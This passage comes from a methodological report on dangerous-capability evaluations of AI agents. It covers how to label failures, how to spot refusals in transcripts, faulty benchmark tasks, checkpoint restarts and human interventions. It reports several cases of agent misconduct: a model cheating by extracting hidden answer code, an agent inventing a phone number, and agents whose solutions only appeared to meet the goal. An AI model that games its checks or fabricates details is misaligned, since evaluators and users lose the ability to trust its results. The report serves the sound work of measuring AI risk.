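The term "real failure" can be misleading, because METR's definition includes failures that a better scaffold would prevent, if that scaffold would take a lot of work to design. A well-funded group could do that work. A real failure therefore marks the limit of what the model can do with moderate work on the scaffold, and the label can go out of date. One of METR's examples from 2024 is the difficulty of compressing the state of a long task to fit the context window. Scaffolds now routinely attempt this compression.

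METR had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or tested experimentally whether the three categories are natural groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### What has tested the categories since

METR later applied the scheme to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had attempted 77 tasks in a simple scaffold. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and six as tradeoffs. Bad reasoning accounted for 28% of the failures, bad plans for 16% and answers submitted too early for 12%.

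METR then took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its own reasoning didn't support. METR corrected each unsupported conclusion and let the runs continue. Four of the runs succeeded, and three of the other six got stuck repeating the same action.

This small experiment suggests that some failures labelled spurious can be fixed, but that the share of failures with that label overstates how much fixes would help. If four in ten of the 78 spurious failures had become successes, that would be about 31 of the 152 failed runs, or 20%, compared with the 51% labelled spurious. The rate for other faults may be lower, because METR chose one it expected to be among the easiest to fix. But METR fixed only one kind of mistake, and a more thorough repair might have made more runs succeed. There was also no comparison group, so some of the ten runs might have succeeded on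 a second try without any correction.

In late 2024 METR evaluated two early reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini. Neither did better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities, so the low scores were not a usable negative result. Small changes to the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access to the models ended.

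An outside commentator took about 70% of the failures in METR's o1 work to be essentially spurious. A METR researcher replied that the criteria for classing a failure as spurious were broad, and estimated that with earlier models, a small amount of effort would fix about half of the problems METR classed that way. By that estimate, about 35% of the failures would have been easy to fix, which is still enough to make a low score untrustworthy.

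### AISI's 6,390 transcripts

The largest review of failures in a harmful domain is AISI's, published in October 2025. It covers nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 CTFs, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The agents worked in a ReAct loop, and whenever a model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold inserted a message telling it to continue. AISI called the developers A and B and numbered each one's models from oldest to newest.

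AISI began by reading failed transcripts from ten tasks. Two models, B4 and B5, refused outright or triggered the developer's usage policy warnings. A1, B2 and B3 tried at first, then gave up by declaring the task impossible, asking the user for help, or summarising their progress and stopping.

AISI then counted simple features across all the transcripts. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in those transcripts were versions of the same apology and refusal. B4 usually submitted these refusals through the flag-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Counts also helped reveal the softer refusals. A typical message from A1, B2 or B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models, and the long messages tended to appear where the agent had stopped using its tools. B1, B2 and B3 called a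 tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that two agents did so in fewer than half.

A keyword search confirmed the outright refusals, finding a stock refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a policy warning in 31% of B5's. Softer refusals have no fixed wording, so AISI had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements such as claims that the task couldn't be solved with the information given. On ten unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 made such claims, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages.

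Each method missed things that another found. B5 hardly registered in the GPT-4.1 scan, even though the keyword search had found many refusals and warnings in its transcripts. The scan covered only a few tasks and measured the share of messages within each transcript, so it would miss refusals on other tasks and barely register those limited to one or two messages. Reading a sample gave AISI ideas about what to look for, but only the counts and searches showed how common each problem was.

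Scanning transcripts costs little compared with the harm a wrong conclusion could do. AISI paid about £30 to check 90 transcripts of failed attempts for one statement. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, and probably less because successful attempts were usually shorter.

AISI could not say how many more tasks B4 would have solved without refusals. That depends on how the refusals were distributed across tasks. If B4 refused 30% of attempts at random, it would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of refusing all ten attempts at a given task, and the refusals would barely affect the share of tasks it solved at least once. If it always refused the same 30% of tasks, it never really attempted them. There is weak evidence for the second pattern. In failed attempts at ten tasks that no model solved, B4 barely used its two main working tools on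 seven. If refusals were random at a 30% rate, seven or more out of ten would occur only about 1% of the time, although ten attempts are a small sample.

These tests used component tasks and fairly old models. The softer refusals had almost disappeared in A4 and B5, the newest model from each developer. But B5's outright refusals show that a newer model can still fail by refusing, and a refusal at any one step is enough to stop an end-to-end run.

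### When the task itself is broken

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected documented reasons why scores come out too low. The model may refuse or deliberately underperform. Tools may be missing, the benchmark's instructions may conflict with the scaffold's, the scoring software may reject correct answers, the budget may run out, or the scaffold may not suit the model. In some evaluations, tool errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks.

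For their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined the results of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. An agent got credit for a task only if it would succeed five times out of five. The researchers looked for clues in tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They then had two language models judge whether each failure was the agent's fault, and checked the tasks by hand.

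Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or scoring errors. When the researchers excluded these 25 tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

For the average to rise that much, the agents must have scored only about 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, so the original score was close to half of what it would have been on sound tasks alone. The failures on the faulty tasks were therefore almost no evidence about the agents' abilities, though this does not prove that the agents could do corrected versions. An end-to-end simulation is in effect a single task, so one fault like these could invalidate the whole negative result. The review examined only failed runs, so it could not find faults that had let wrong behaviour pass.

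Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for such reviews:

- Decide what the review is meant to establish, because this determines which errors matter most.
- Make sure that the log contains everything relevant, including the instructions the agent received.
- Write down precise rules for each label, and check the labels against human readers, preferably on transcripts that nobody used to write the rules.
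- Compare how often a label appears in failed and successful runs, and don't claim that it caused the failures without an experiment.

They also answer the objection that this only shifts the problem to the judges, which are language models too, and that reading million-token transcripts is expensive. They think finding a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. The second point is convincing for long runs, where an eleventh failure in the same setup adds very little to the first ten.

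### One lost password, three possible labels

The following invented log comes from an agent with a budget of 100 million tokens in a simulated company network.

| Tokens used | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| 14 million | The agent finds the password for an account that it will need later. |
| 15 million | The transcript reaches its limit. The model writes a summary that mentions the account but leaves out the password. |
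| 22 million | A tool crashes. The scaffold restarts it, and the agent continues. |
| 31 million | At step 22 of 32, the agent needs the password. It tries three wrong ones. |
| 33 million | The agent reports that the objective is out of reach and ends the run. |

The crash is a bug, but it didn't affect the outcome. The early stop probably did, because the agent gave up with two thirds of its budget left and could have gone back to where it first found the password. METR lists giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure.

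The lost password is harder to classify because METR's examples support all three labels. METR lists overly short summaries as a tradeoff and the difficulty of compressing a long task as a real failure. But the failure is spurious if the scaffold is poor and an easy, general improvement would prevent the loss. The reviewer has to look beyond the excerpt to decide which label fits.

| What the reviewer finds | Most suitable label |
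|---|---|
| The agent had nowhere to save notes outside the transcript | Spurious, because a notes file is easy to add and useful on nearly all long tasks |
| The agent had a notes file but didn't use it, and telling it to take notes makes it waste tokens on other tasks | Tradeoff |
| The agent had saved the password and read it again, but failed to connect it with the account | Real |
| The agent takes notes as instructed, but a different vital fact is missing each time | Real |

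If the log shows no notes file, the failure is best labelled spurious, since a competent attacker would add one. METR would then allow the evaluator to count the run as a success, but this is too generous for a long chain. The agent still had to get past step 22 and complete ten more steps. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it would complete those ten only 60% of the time. A run that failed at step 10, with 22 steps left, would finish only 32% of the time even if that failure were completely fixed.

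### When the agent cheats

An evaluator may also doubt a successful run because the agent cheated. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to use its software tasks to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every attempt at Zero Energy. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

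| How METR treats the cheating runs | Task length at which Sol succeeds half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. A run in which the agent cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the run as either a failure or a success means assuming the answer. Leaving such runs out could also bias the estimate, because agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, and it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

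METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Its own measurement could not settle the question, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats. It would therefore learn more from new runs with the loopholes closed and the rules stated more clearly than from a better argument about how to score the old ones.

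Cheating is harder to distinguish from legitimate success in a simulated attack, because the test partly measures whether the agent can find weaknesses that the designers overlooked. An agent that finds an unplanned route through the simulated network has demonstrated this ability, but reading the answer from the scoring software is cheating.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers who read the same transcript can disagree about what went wrong. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators independently identified which part of a multi-agent system was mainly responsible for each failure and at which step the failure began. Their agreement was 0.72 on the part and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

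Stricter rules can raise agreement. *AgentRx* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement among three annotators who labeled 30 runs using a fixed list of mutually exclusive error types. But agreement does not make a label correct. The annotation rules in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) require annotators to blame one agent even if none made an obvious mistake, and to settle uncertain cases by discussion and a vote. Every run therefore gets a single answer, with no evidence that correcting the chosen step would have changed the outcome. METR's categories are even harder to apply, because the reviewer has to predict whether an easy fix exists and whether it would work on other tasks.

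The τ-Bench study is useful for comparison because a team from Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that review only after finishing their own.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged as faulty | Share of these flags that Kirgis and colleagues shared | Share of their 25 faulty tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
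| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The model judges found nearly all the faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. An evaluator who deleted everything GPT-5 flagged would have thrown out 12 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. These judges work best as a filter for choosing what people should read. Their detection rates may also be too high, because the human reviewers started from an automated list and may have been influenced by it.

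Missed faults are the more serious problem for a negative result, and evaluators rarely measure them. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), people checked a sample of the runs that a model judge had flagged and found that between 87% and 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the benchmark. They did not check for missed cases in the same way because this is much harder with long, complex transcripts. Suppose that 50 of 100 failures are spurious and a judge flags 30, of which 28 are correct. Then 93% of the judge's flags are correct, but it has missed 22 spurious failures. To discover this, a person has to read a random sample of the unflagged failures. The evaluator could also plant known faults in a few runs and see whether the reviewers find them.

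Longer transcripts are harder for the judge to assess. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that even leading models did very poorly on a 2025 benchmark for locating the step at which a run went wrong. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists as open questions how quickly automated scans become less reliable as transcripts get longer, and how much results vary when the scans are repeated on the same logs. Evaluators can use *Transect* (2026), a software package for analysing long runs, to repeat each judgement and have a model check some of the results. Repetition reveals inconsistent judgements, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

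### Hindsight

A reviewer who knows that a run failed will look for the mistake that caused the failure and usually find a candidate, because a long transcript contains many errors. Successful runs contain errors too. In the command-line runs described earlier, around 40% of the successes included an error that the agent diagnosed and repaired.

One remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used a language model to mark errors in 500 debates in which AI agents had reached the right answer, without telling the model how the debates ended, and compared these errors with those in failed debates. Suppose agents lose a password in 60% of failed runs. If they lose it in only 15% of successful runs, the loss probably matters. If they lose it in 55% of successful runs, they usually recover from it, and the reviewer should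 look for another cause.

An evaluator can't compare failed runs with successful ones if no run has succeeded, which is when they want to report a negative result. They can instead compare runs that got past a particular milestone with runs that got stuck there, or use for comparison successful runs on a harmless task of similar length.

### Who benefits from the label

Labeling a failure real or spurious changes the score, so it matters who does the labeling. A developer that wants to release a model without costly safeguards benefits when reviewers call failures real, because those failures keep the score low. Calling them spurious helps anyone who wants the model to look powerful or the danger to look urgent. METR acknowledges that wrong labels can push the estimate in either direction.

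METR's guidelines are stricter about errors that hide ability. METR says that decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score, and that a significantly lower score after such decisions is evidence of gaming. It suggests that an outside reviewer read the transcripts and confirm that every run counted as a failure has an explanation and belongs to a category that the rules allow to count as failures. Evaluators need stronger grounds to discount a success, and may change and rerun a task only if it has a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that it has become much easier.

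This asymmetry suits a test for dangerous capabilities, where overlooking an ability is the worse mistake. However, an evaluator who keeps repeating failed runs and never repeats successful ones will overestimate the success rate. As with picking the best of many scaffolds, this does little to weaken a negative result, as long as the evaluator reports the number of repeats.

### Why a rerun is stronger than a label

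An evaluator who calls a failure spurious is predicting what would have happened after a fix. They can test the prediction by making the fix and running the task again. In the invented example, they would add a notes file and start ten new runs.

| Result of the new runs | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|
| At least one run reaches the objective | The model can complete the operation, whatever the reviewers thought of the earlier failures |
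| The agents get past step 22 but fail later | The lost password was fixable, but something else also stands in the way |
| The agents still lose the password | The fix was inadequate, or the failure was real after all |

A single success isn't enough to show that the notes file made the difference. Suppose that none of the original ten runs succeeded and three of the new ones did. If the file had no effect, all three successes would still fall among the new runs about 11% of the time. The evaluator needs stronger evidence only to explain the failures, for example to decide whether to add notes files to other tests.

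Reruns also strengthen a negative result if the model still fails. In the earlier example with a 30% risk of a blocking fault, ten failures left the evaluator with a 24% belief that the model can do the task. If reviewers then read the transcripts and find no blocking fault, but would miss an existing one half the time, the belief falls to about 17%. If they do find one, the belief returns to about 50%. But if the evaluator then repairs the fault, cuts the remaining setup risk to 5% and sees ten more failures, the belief falls to 7%.

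A new run starts from the beginning, so it may fail before it reaches the repaired step. If three runs in ten reach step 22, ten expensive reruns test the notes file only about three times.

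## Restarting from checkpoints and letting people help

If the test software saves copies of the simulation and the agent's transcript along the way, an evaluator who wants to test a fix at step 22 can start each new attempt just before that step instead of replaying the first 21. A person can also step in during a run, for example to restart a crashed tool or point out something the agent has overlooked. Both methods greatly reduce the resources long tests need, but they change what a result means, because the agent no longer carries out the whole operation alone in one run.

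### Four kinds of intervention

In the invented run above, the agent found a password, lost it when the scaffold compacted the transcript, and gave up at step 22 of 32. An evaluator could intervene in four ways.

| Intervention | In this example | If the agent then finishes | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun from a saved state | Start new attempts from the moment just after the agent found the password | The model can complete the operation, if it reached the saved state unaided | The remaining steps are hard, or the saved state already contains a mistake |
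| Repair a fault and continue | Put the lost password back into the summary | The model can do the rest once the fault is gone | Something else also stands in the way |
| Supply a completed step | Log the agent in to the account it needs | The model can do the steps after 22, but may be unable to do step 22 | A later step is a barrier too |
| Give a hint | Tell the agent to look again at a file it has already read | The model can use the idea, but may be unable to find it alone | The missing idea was not the only problem, or the hint was a poor one |

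Restarting a run from a saved state, or checkpoint, gives the strongest evidence of ability. If the model reached the checkpoint without help, the steps before and after it form a complete unaided route that could have occurred in one run. One successful restart therefore shows that the model can complete the operation, as long as both parts together fit within a normal budget. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed, which has to be estimated from repeated runs. If three runs in ten reach step 22 and four restarts in ten finish from there, the estimated success rate is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%.

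Whether an intervention is a repair or a supplied step depends on what the agent had already achieved. Restoring a password that the agent had found is a repair, but giving it to an agent that never found it does part of the operation for the agent. As METR warns, even after thorough repairs, the test may underestimate the agent's capabilities, because some fixable weaknesses never appear as specific failures.

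Evaluators often combine several interventions without noticing. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking the Residual* that resetting the environment to a correct state, repairing a state the agent produced, clearing the transcript and revealing the goal of the current stage each test something different. Suppose an evaluator starts a fresh agent at stage 3 of a simulation, with a clean network, an empty transcript and an instruction to reach the database. The evaluator has completed the first two stages for the agent, spared it a long transcript and given it a hint.

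### What a saved state has to contain

A restart needs an accurate copy of the original state. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, each checkpoint stores the state of the environment, everything the agent had seen, the configuration of its tools and a procedure for restoring it all. The software then compares the restored copy with the original, for example by checking database values and recorded tool outputs, and lets the model act only if they match. The evaluators' notes about the error are hidden from the model unless the experiment tests the effect of revealing them.

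A checkpoint needs to include the other machines the agent can change, as well as its own. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that can undo an agent's changes to its working files but cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services. In a simulated company network, most of what the agent does affects other machines. If the agent locked an account on one of them before the restart, the account stays locked unless the evaluator restores that machine too.

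Leftover changes can also help the agent. In RAND's tests of AI agents on its cyber challenges, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier. RAND treats this as a warning about real systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an attack. It also matters to evaluators, because the second agent has received a completed step that nobody recorded.

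The newest checkpoint isn't always the right one to restart from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved version of its work and later an experimental version that fails a required check. Restarting from the later version keeps the faulty work. An evaluator should therefore keep several checkpoints from each run and inspect their contents.

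### Estimating a rare success stage by stage

Restarts can also put a number on an operation that no run has completed. The evaluator divides the operation into stages and estimates q for each one, meaning the probability that the agent passes that stage once it has passed all the earlier ones. The probability of completing a four-stage operation is then

P = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄.

Suppose a task has four stages, each with a 30% success rate. The true end-to-end rate is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so there is an 85% chance that all 20 full runs fail. If they do, the 95% upper bound on the end-to-end rate is 14%, 17 times the true rate. With 20 restarts at each stage, the evaluator would instead see about six successes per stage. If the counts were 5, 7, 6 and 4, the estimate would be 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.30 × 0.20, or about 0.5%.

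Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the error of such an estimate. A stage attempted m times contributes (1 − q)/(mq) to the squared relative error. In this example, each of the four stages contributes 0.7/(20 × 0.3), or 0.117. The total is 0.467, whose square root is 0.68, so the relative error is about 70%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 3%, but an evaluator would need about 260 full runs to match its precision.

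The 80 stage attempts cost about as much as 20 full runs if stuck agents keep working until their budget runs out. If runs end at the first failed stage, they cover only 1.4 stages on average, and the same money would buy about 56 full runs. Even then, there is a 63% chance that all 56 would fail. Restarting from checkpoints works less well when one stage is much harder than the others. If a stage has a 2% success rate, there is a two-in-three chance that all 20 restarts will fail, making the estimate for the whole operation zero. The evaluator should then move most of the remaining attempts to that stage.

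Phuong and colleagues introduced a version of this method for dangerous capability tests in March 2024. They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models on tasks related to an AI system spreading copies of itself, starting the agent ten times from a prepared state at each milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed one of these tasks, which had four milestones. Both models failed all ten attempts at every milestone. From these failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated with 97.5% confidence that a single complete attempt had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of succeeding. At the same confidence level, 40 failed full runs would give an upper bound of only about 9%.

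Part of this large difference comes from assumptions. Before testing, Phuong and colleagues assumed that every success rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely at each milestone, and that the rates at different milestones were independent. With four milestones, these assumptions imply an average end-to-end success rate of 1 in 16. With eight, they imply 1 in 256. Dividing the same task into more milestones therefore makes the model look safer before anyone has tested it.

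### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The formula is exact only if the evaluator measures each stage from the states that agents actually leave behind. A state prepared by the designers is usually cleaner, with no half-finished changes, locked accounts or misleading notes, and the agent starts with a short transcript.

Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a software benchmark of 100 chains containing 304 bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs on average when each attempt started from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures in its baseline setting (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when starting from the correct version. If success at each of stages 2 to 4 of the example fell in the same proportion, the true end-to-end rate would be about 0.2%, a quarter of the estimate from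 clean restarts.

The estimate can also be too low. Suppose 30% of runs begin with the agent adopting a good habit, such as keeping careful notes, and those runs pass every stage while all others fail every stage. Fresh agents would pass each stage 30% of the time, so the evaluator would again calculate 0.8%. But the true rate is 30%, because any run that passes stage 1 passes the rest. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a two-stage version of this example to show why the success rate at each stage must not depend on what happened earlier in the run. They also cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can understate end-to-end success. Multiplying the stage rates also doesn't account for an agent skipping a milestone or finding another route.

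These errors matter most when evaluators use the estimate to guarantee safety. If success at different stages can be related in any way, 40 failures spread over four milestones are no stronger evidence than 40 failed full runs, and the bound returns to about 9%. To claim anything stronger, the evaluator must argue that the agent would do no better in states it reached on its own than in the prepared ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the stage tests do not check this assumption.

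Another problem is that comparing stages shows where a failure appears, which may be long after the mistake that caused it. For example, an agent may write down the wrong machine name at step 5 and fail because of it at step 25. Restarts from a clean state at step 24 would succeed, and restarts from the agent's own state at step 24 would fail, although the model is equally able in both cases.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared rules for abandoning a failing run and starting again with the remaining budget. On average, the best moment to abandon a run came after 7 steps, but OpenAI's model o3 judged that runs had gone wrong at step 44. Starting again at the best moment raised expected success from 44% to 57%, assuming that the rule never interrupted a run that was going to succeed. Following the judgements of any of the four models tested lowered success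 by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the newer models also interrupted runs that would have succeeded. An evaluator should therefore restart from several points in the run, not only from just before the visible failure. If the agent usually succeeds from step 4 but never from step 8, the damage probably happened between those steps.

### Using the agent's own states

An evaluator can avoid much of the clean-state problem by starting each stage from the states that successful runs reached in the previous one. In the example, about six of 20 runs would pass stage 1. The evaluator saves their final states and transcripts, and spreads the 20 attempts at stage 2 across them. Successful attempts then become the starting points for stage 3, and so on. Mistakes and good habits in the transcripts carry over to later stages. The estimate is noisier than the formula implies, because many later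 attempts build on the same few early runs.

Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, used saved states to compare two trained versions of the same model on simulated household tasks. One version worked until it was exactly two actions from success, and both versions then continued from identical copies of that state. This made it possible to measure how often each version reached a promising state separately from how often it finished from there. The version with further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, reached such states about six times as often as the other and was also better at finishing from them.

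Liu and Qian also show why an evaluator has to count the runs that never reach the stage being measured. They tested whether using a better version of an agent to finish a task helped more when that version had also done the early work. It did when they counted every run, but when they counted only runs that had reached a promising state, the estimate pointed the other way, with a wide margin of error. A weak agent may reach that state only on easy tasks, which would make it look better at finishing than it is. In a long simulation, a 50% finishing rate among runs that reach the last stage could likewise be based on two lucky runs out of 50.

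If no run passes a stage, the agent has not produced a checkpoint from which to start the next stage. The evaluator then has to supply that checkpoint and should report all later results as assisted.

### What a failure costs the attacker

A low end-to-end success rate is reassuring only if each failure sends the attacker back to the start. Suppose an operation has four stages, and an attacker has 20 tries, each at one stage with a 30% chance of success. If every failure means starting again from stage 1, the attacker has a 10% chance of completing the operation. If the attacker can retry from the stage that failed, the chance is 89%.

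Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this distinction to the Gemini record of 40 failures. They calculated how many tries at individual milestones an attacker could make before the risk of completing the task might exceed 1%. Under their assumptions, the limit is 185 tries if every failure erases all progress and 10 if the attacker keeps all progress. An evaluator who reports a stage-by-stage estimate should therefore state which case the threat model assumes. Cyber operations probably fall in between, since an intruder may keep a stolen password after losing access to a machine.

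### Hints, and help measured in bits

Hints take less work than saved states because the evaluator only has to write them. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divided 40 CTFs from professional competitions into subtasks, each with a question and an answer. A question might ask which file contains a weakness, and so tell the agent that there is one. The last question always asks for the flag, so the researchers could compare how often an agent found it with and without the preceding questions.

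Eight models made one attempt at each task and together found 31 flags without guidance and 35 with it, a smaller gain than one might expect. Four models did better with guidance, three did worse and one did the same. No model's score changed by more than three tasks, and chance could explain differences that small. The budgets also differed. Agents had 15 turns for a whole task without guidance and five turns for each subtask with it, so a guided agent may have had too few turns for the final question.

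The hints did extend what one model could solve. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with them GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes. On the hardest task, the hints named a technique the solution needed, but no model could carry it out. Such a failure is more informative than an unaided one because it shows that knowing which technique to use was not enough. Since hints sometimes lowered scores, evaluators cannot treat a score with hints as an upper limit on ability, and should report results both with and without them.

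Phuong and colleagues also measured in bits how much help an expert gave. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a hint that identifies the right one of eight equally plausible plans supplies three bits. This score can show progress before a model completes anything, for instance if one model needs 40 bits of help and its successor needs 10.

However, the number of bits doesn't measure how hard the help was to provide. A random 12-character password of letters and digits contains about 71 bits, but anyone can copy it from a transcript. Choosing between two plans takes one bit, but knowing which is right may take years of experience. An evaluator who uses this measure should also record who could have supplied the help.

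### People who step in during a run

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first tests of this kind, run at METR with human intervention allowed. Four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude attempted 12 tasks related to acquiring resources and operating without human control. An overseer watched each run and intervened mainly to simulate the results of actions that would have affected real people, correct faults in the tools, and override refusals.

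When the model refused, the overseer replaced its statement that it could not do the task with one that it would make a plan, and the run continued. In one run, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability, not willingness, and their replacements never contained information about the task. They intervened for another reason only once in 48 runs, to close a browsing session that had met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated users. The agent then tried other approaches but still failed.

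Even with these repairs, the agents completed only the easiest tasks. These failures are therefore stronger evidence that the agents lacked the ability than failures caused by refusals or broken tools. Kinniment and colleagues still warned that the results set no upper limit on what the models could do, because better scaffolds or further training could produce more capable agents.

A recent example shows how much a few minutes of human help can matter. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about the other requirements, such as certificates, forms and a privacy policy. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

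People intervened five times, four of them for reasons outside the agent's control. Apple's rules require a person for some steps, including two-factor login, and the agent software crashed once. The researchers considered only the other intervention avoidable. The agent could not find login details it had received earlier and asked for help. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key and carried on.

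The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, the agent moved these checks to simpler helper agents without being told to, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour. Preparing the test took about eight hours of human work and another $50, including two rehearsals that exposed faults in the setup.

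Kapoor and colleagues call the lost login details a failure of memory management rather than a lack of capability. That is fair if the question is whether the agent knows how to publish an app. But an end-to-end run also tests whether an agent can keep track of what it has learned over many hours, and an agent with nobody to ask might have stopped there. How much the intervention matters therefore depends on which claim the run is used to support.

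An agent may also act differently if it knows it will be judged on how much help it requests. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for one. The researchers suspect that their instructions may have encouraged this. An evaluator who counts only the requests for help would miss such cases.

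RAND's study of June 2026 involved even less help. The researchers gave Claude Code plain instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers ran the agents themselves instead of recruiting novices, so the conclusion that novices could do the same is an inference. It is plausible, because noticing that a program has stopped responding takes little expertise. An evaluator who counted each hung process as a failure of the model could have reported a negative result that a patient beginner would overturn.

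### Does help overstate what the agent can do?

A fair criticism of assisted runs is that they measure a person and a model together. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and warn that headlines can overstate autonomy if evaluators do not document the help carefully. In one experiment in their survey, two coding agents had to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed when working alone, producing solutions that only appeared to meet the goal, but one succeeded with human guidance. A report that credited the agent alone would have left out the guidance it needed.

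People who misuse a model will often be there to help it. Someone using an agent to break into a network, for example, would likely restart a crashed tool or remind the agent of a password. A test that forbids all help therefore understates the risk from such people. But if the concern is an AI system acting without human control, even a little help during the test can hide an obstacle that would have stopped it.

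The number of simultaneous runs matters too. One operator can easily handle five interventions over ten days, but a thousand such runs would need 5,000. A need for help that one person can easily meet in a single targeted attack may therefore be a real barrier to attacking thousands of targets at once.

The choice of threat model settles most of these questions, as long as the evaluator decides in advance which help it allows.

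| Help given | Novice at the keyboard | Skilled group | No person involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a hung process | Allow | Allow | Allow only if the scaffold could do it automatically |
| Reminding the agent of something it found | Allow | Allow | Do not allow |
| Choosing between technical plans | Allow only a random or uninformed choice | Allow | Do not allow |
| Completing a step that needs expertise | Do not allow | Allow | Do not allow |

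Generous help is the safer choice for a negative result, because failure despite help is stronger evidence that the agent lacks the capability. The evaluator should still include some unaided runs, because a badly chosen hint can lead an agent away from a working route it would have found on its own.

### A form for recording interventions

Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording exactly when, why and how people step in, and publishing the logs so others can check the classification. They found that almost every published test of this kind lacked at least one basic element, such as documented interventions, public logs or a clear statement of what the test measured. The form below covers these points and is filled in for the lost password.

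| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Run and position | Run 7, step 22 of 32, after 33 million tokens |
| What happened | The agent tried three wrong passwords and gave up |
| Type of intervention | Repair and continue |
| Exact help given | Copied the password into the agent's summary and restarted the loop |
| New information for the agent | None; it had found the password at 14 million tokens |
| Who could have given this help | Anyone able to read the transcript |
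| Rule that allowed it | Written before the run: restore facts lost in compaction |
| Human time | 10 minutes |
| Saved state used | Copy at 33 million tokens; all machines matched the original |
| What followed | The agent passed steps 22 to 26 and failed at step 27 |

The evaluator should fill in the same form for help given before the run, such as ready-made accounts, and for each time the agent asked for help and received none. Two people should classify each intervention independently, because telling a repair from a hint is often a matter of judgement.

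The summary should then keep the levels of help apart. For ten runs, it might look like this.

| Help allowed | Runs that finished | Furthest step reached |
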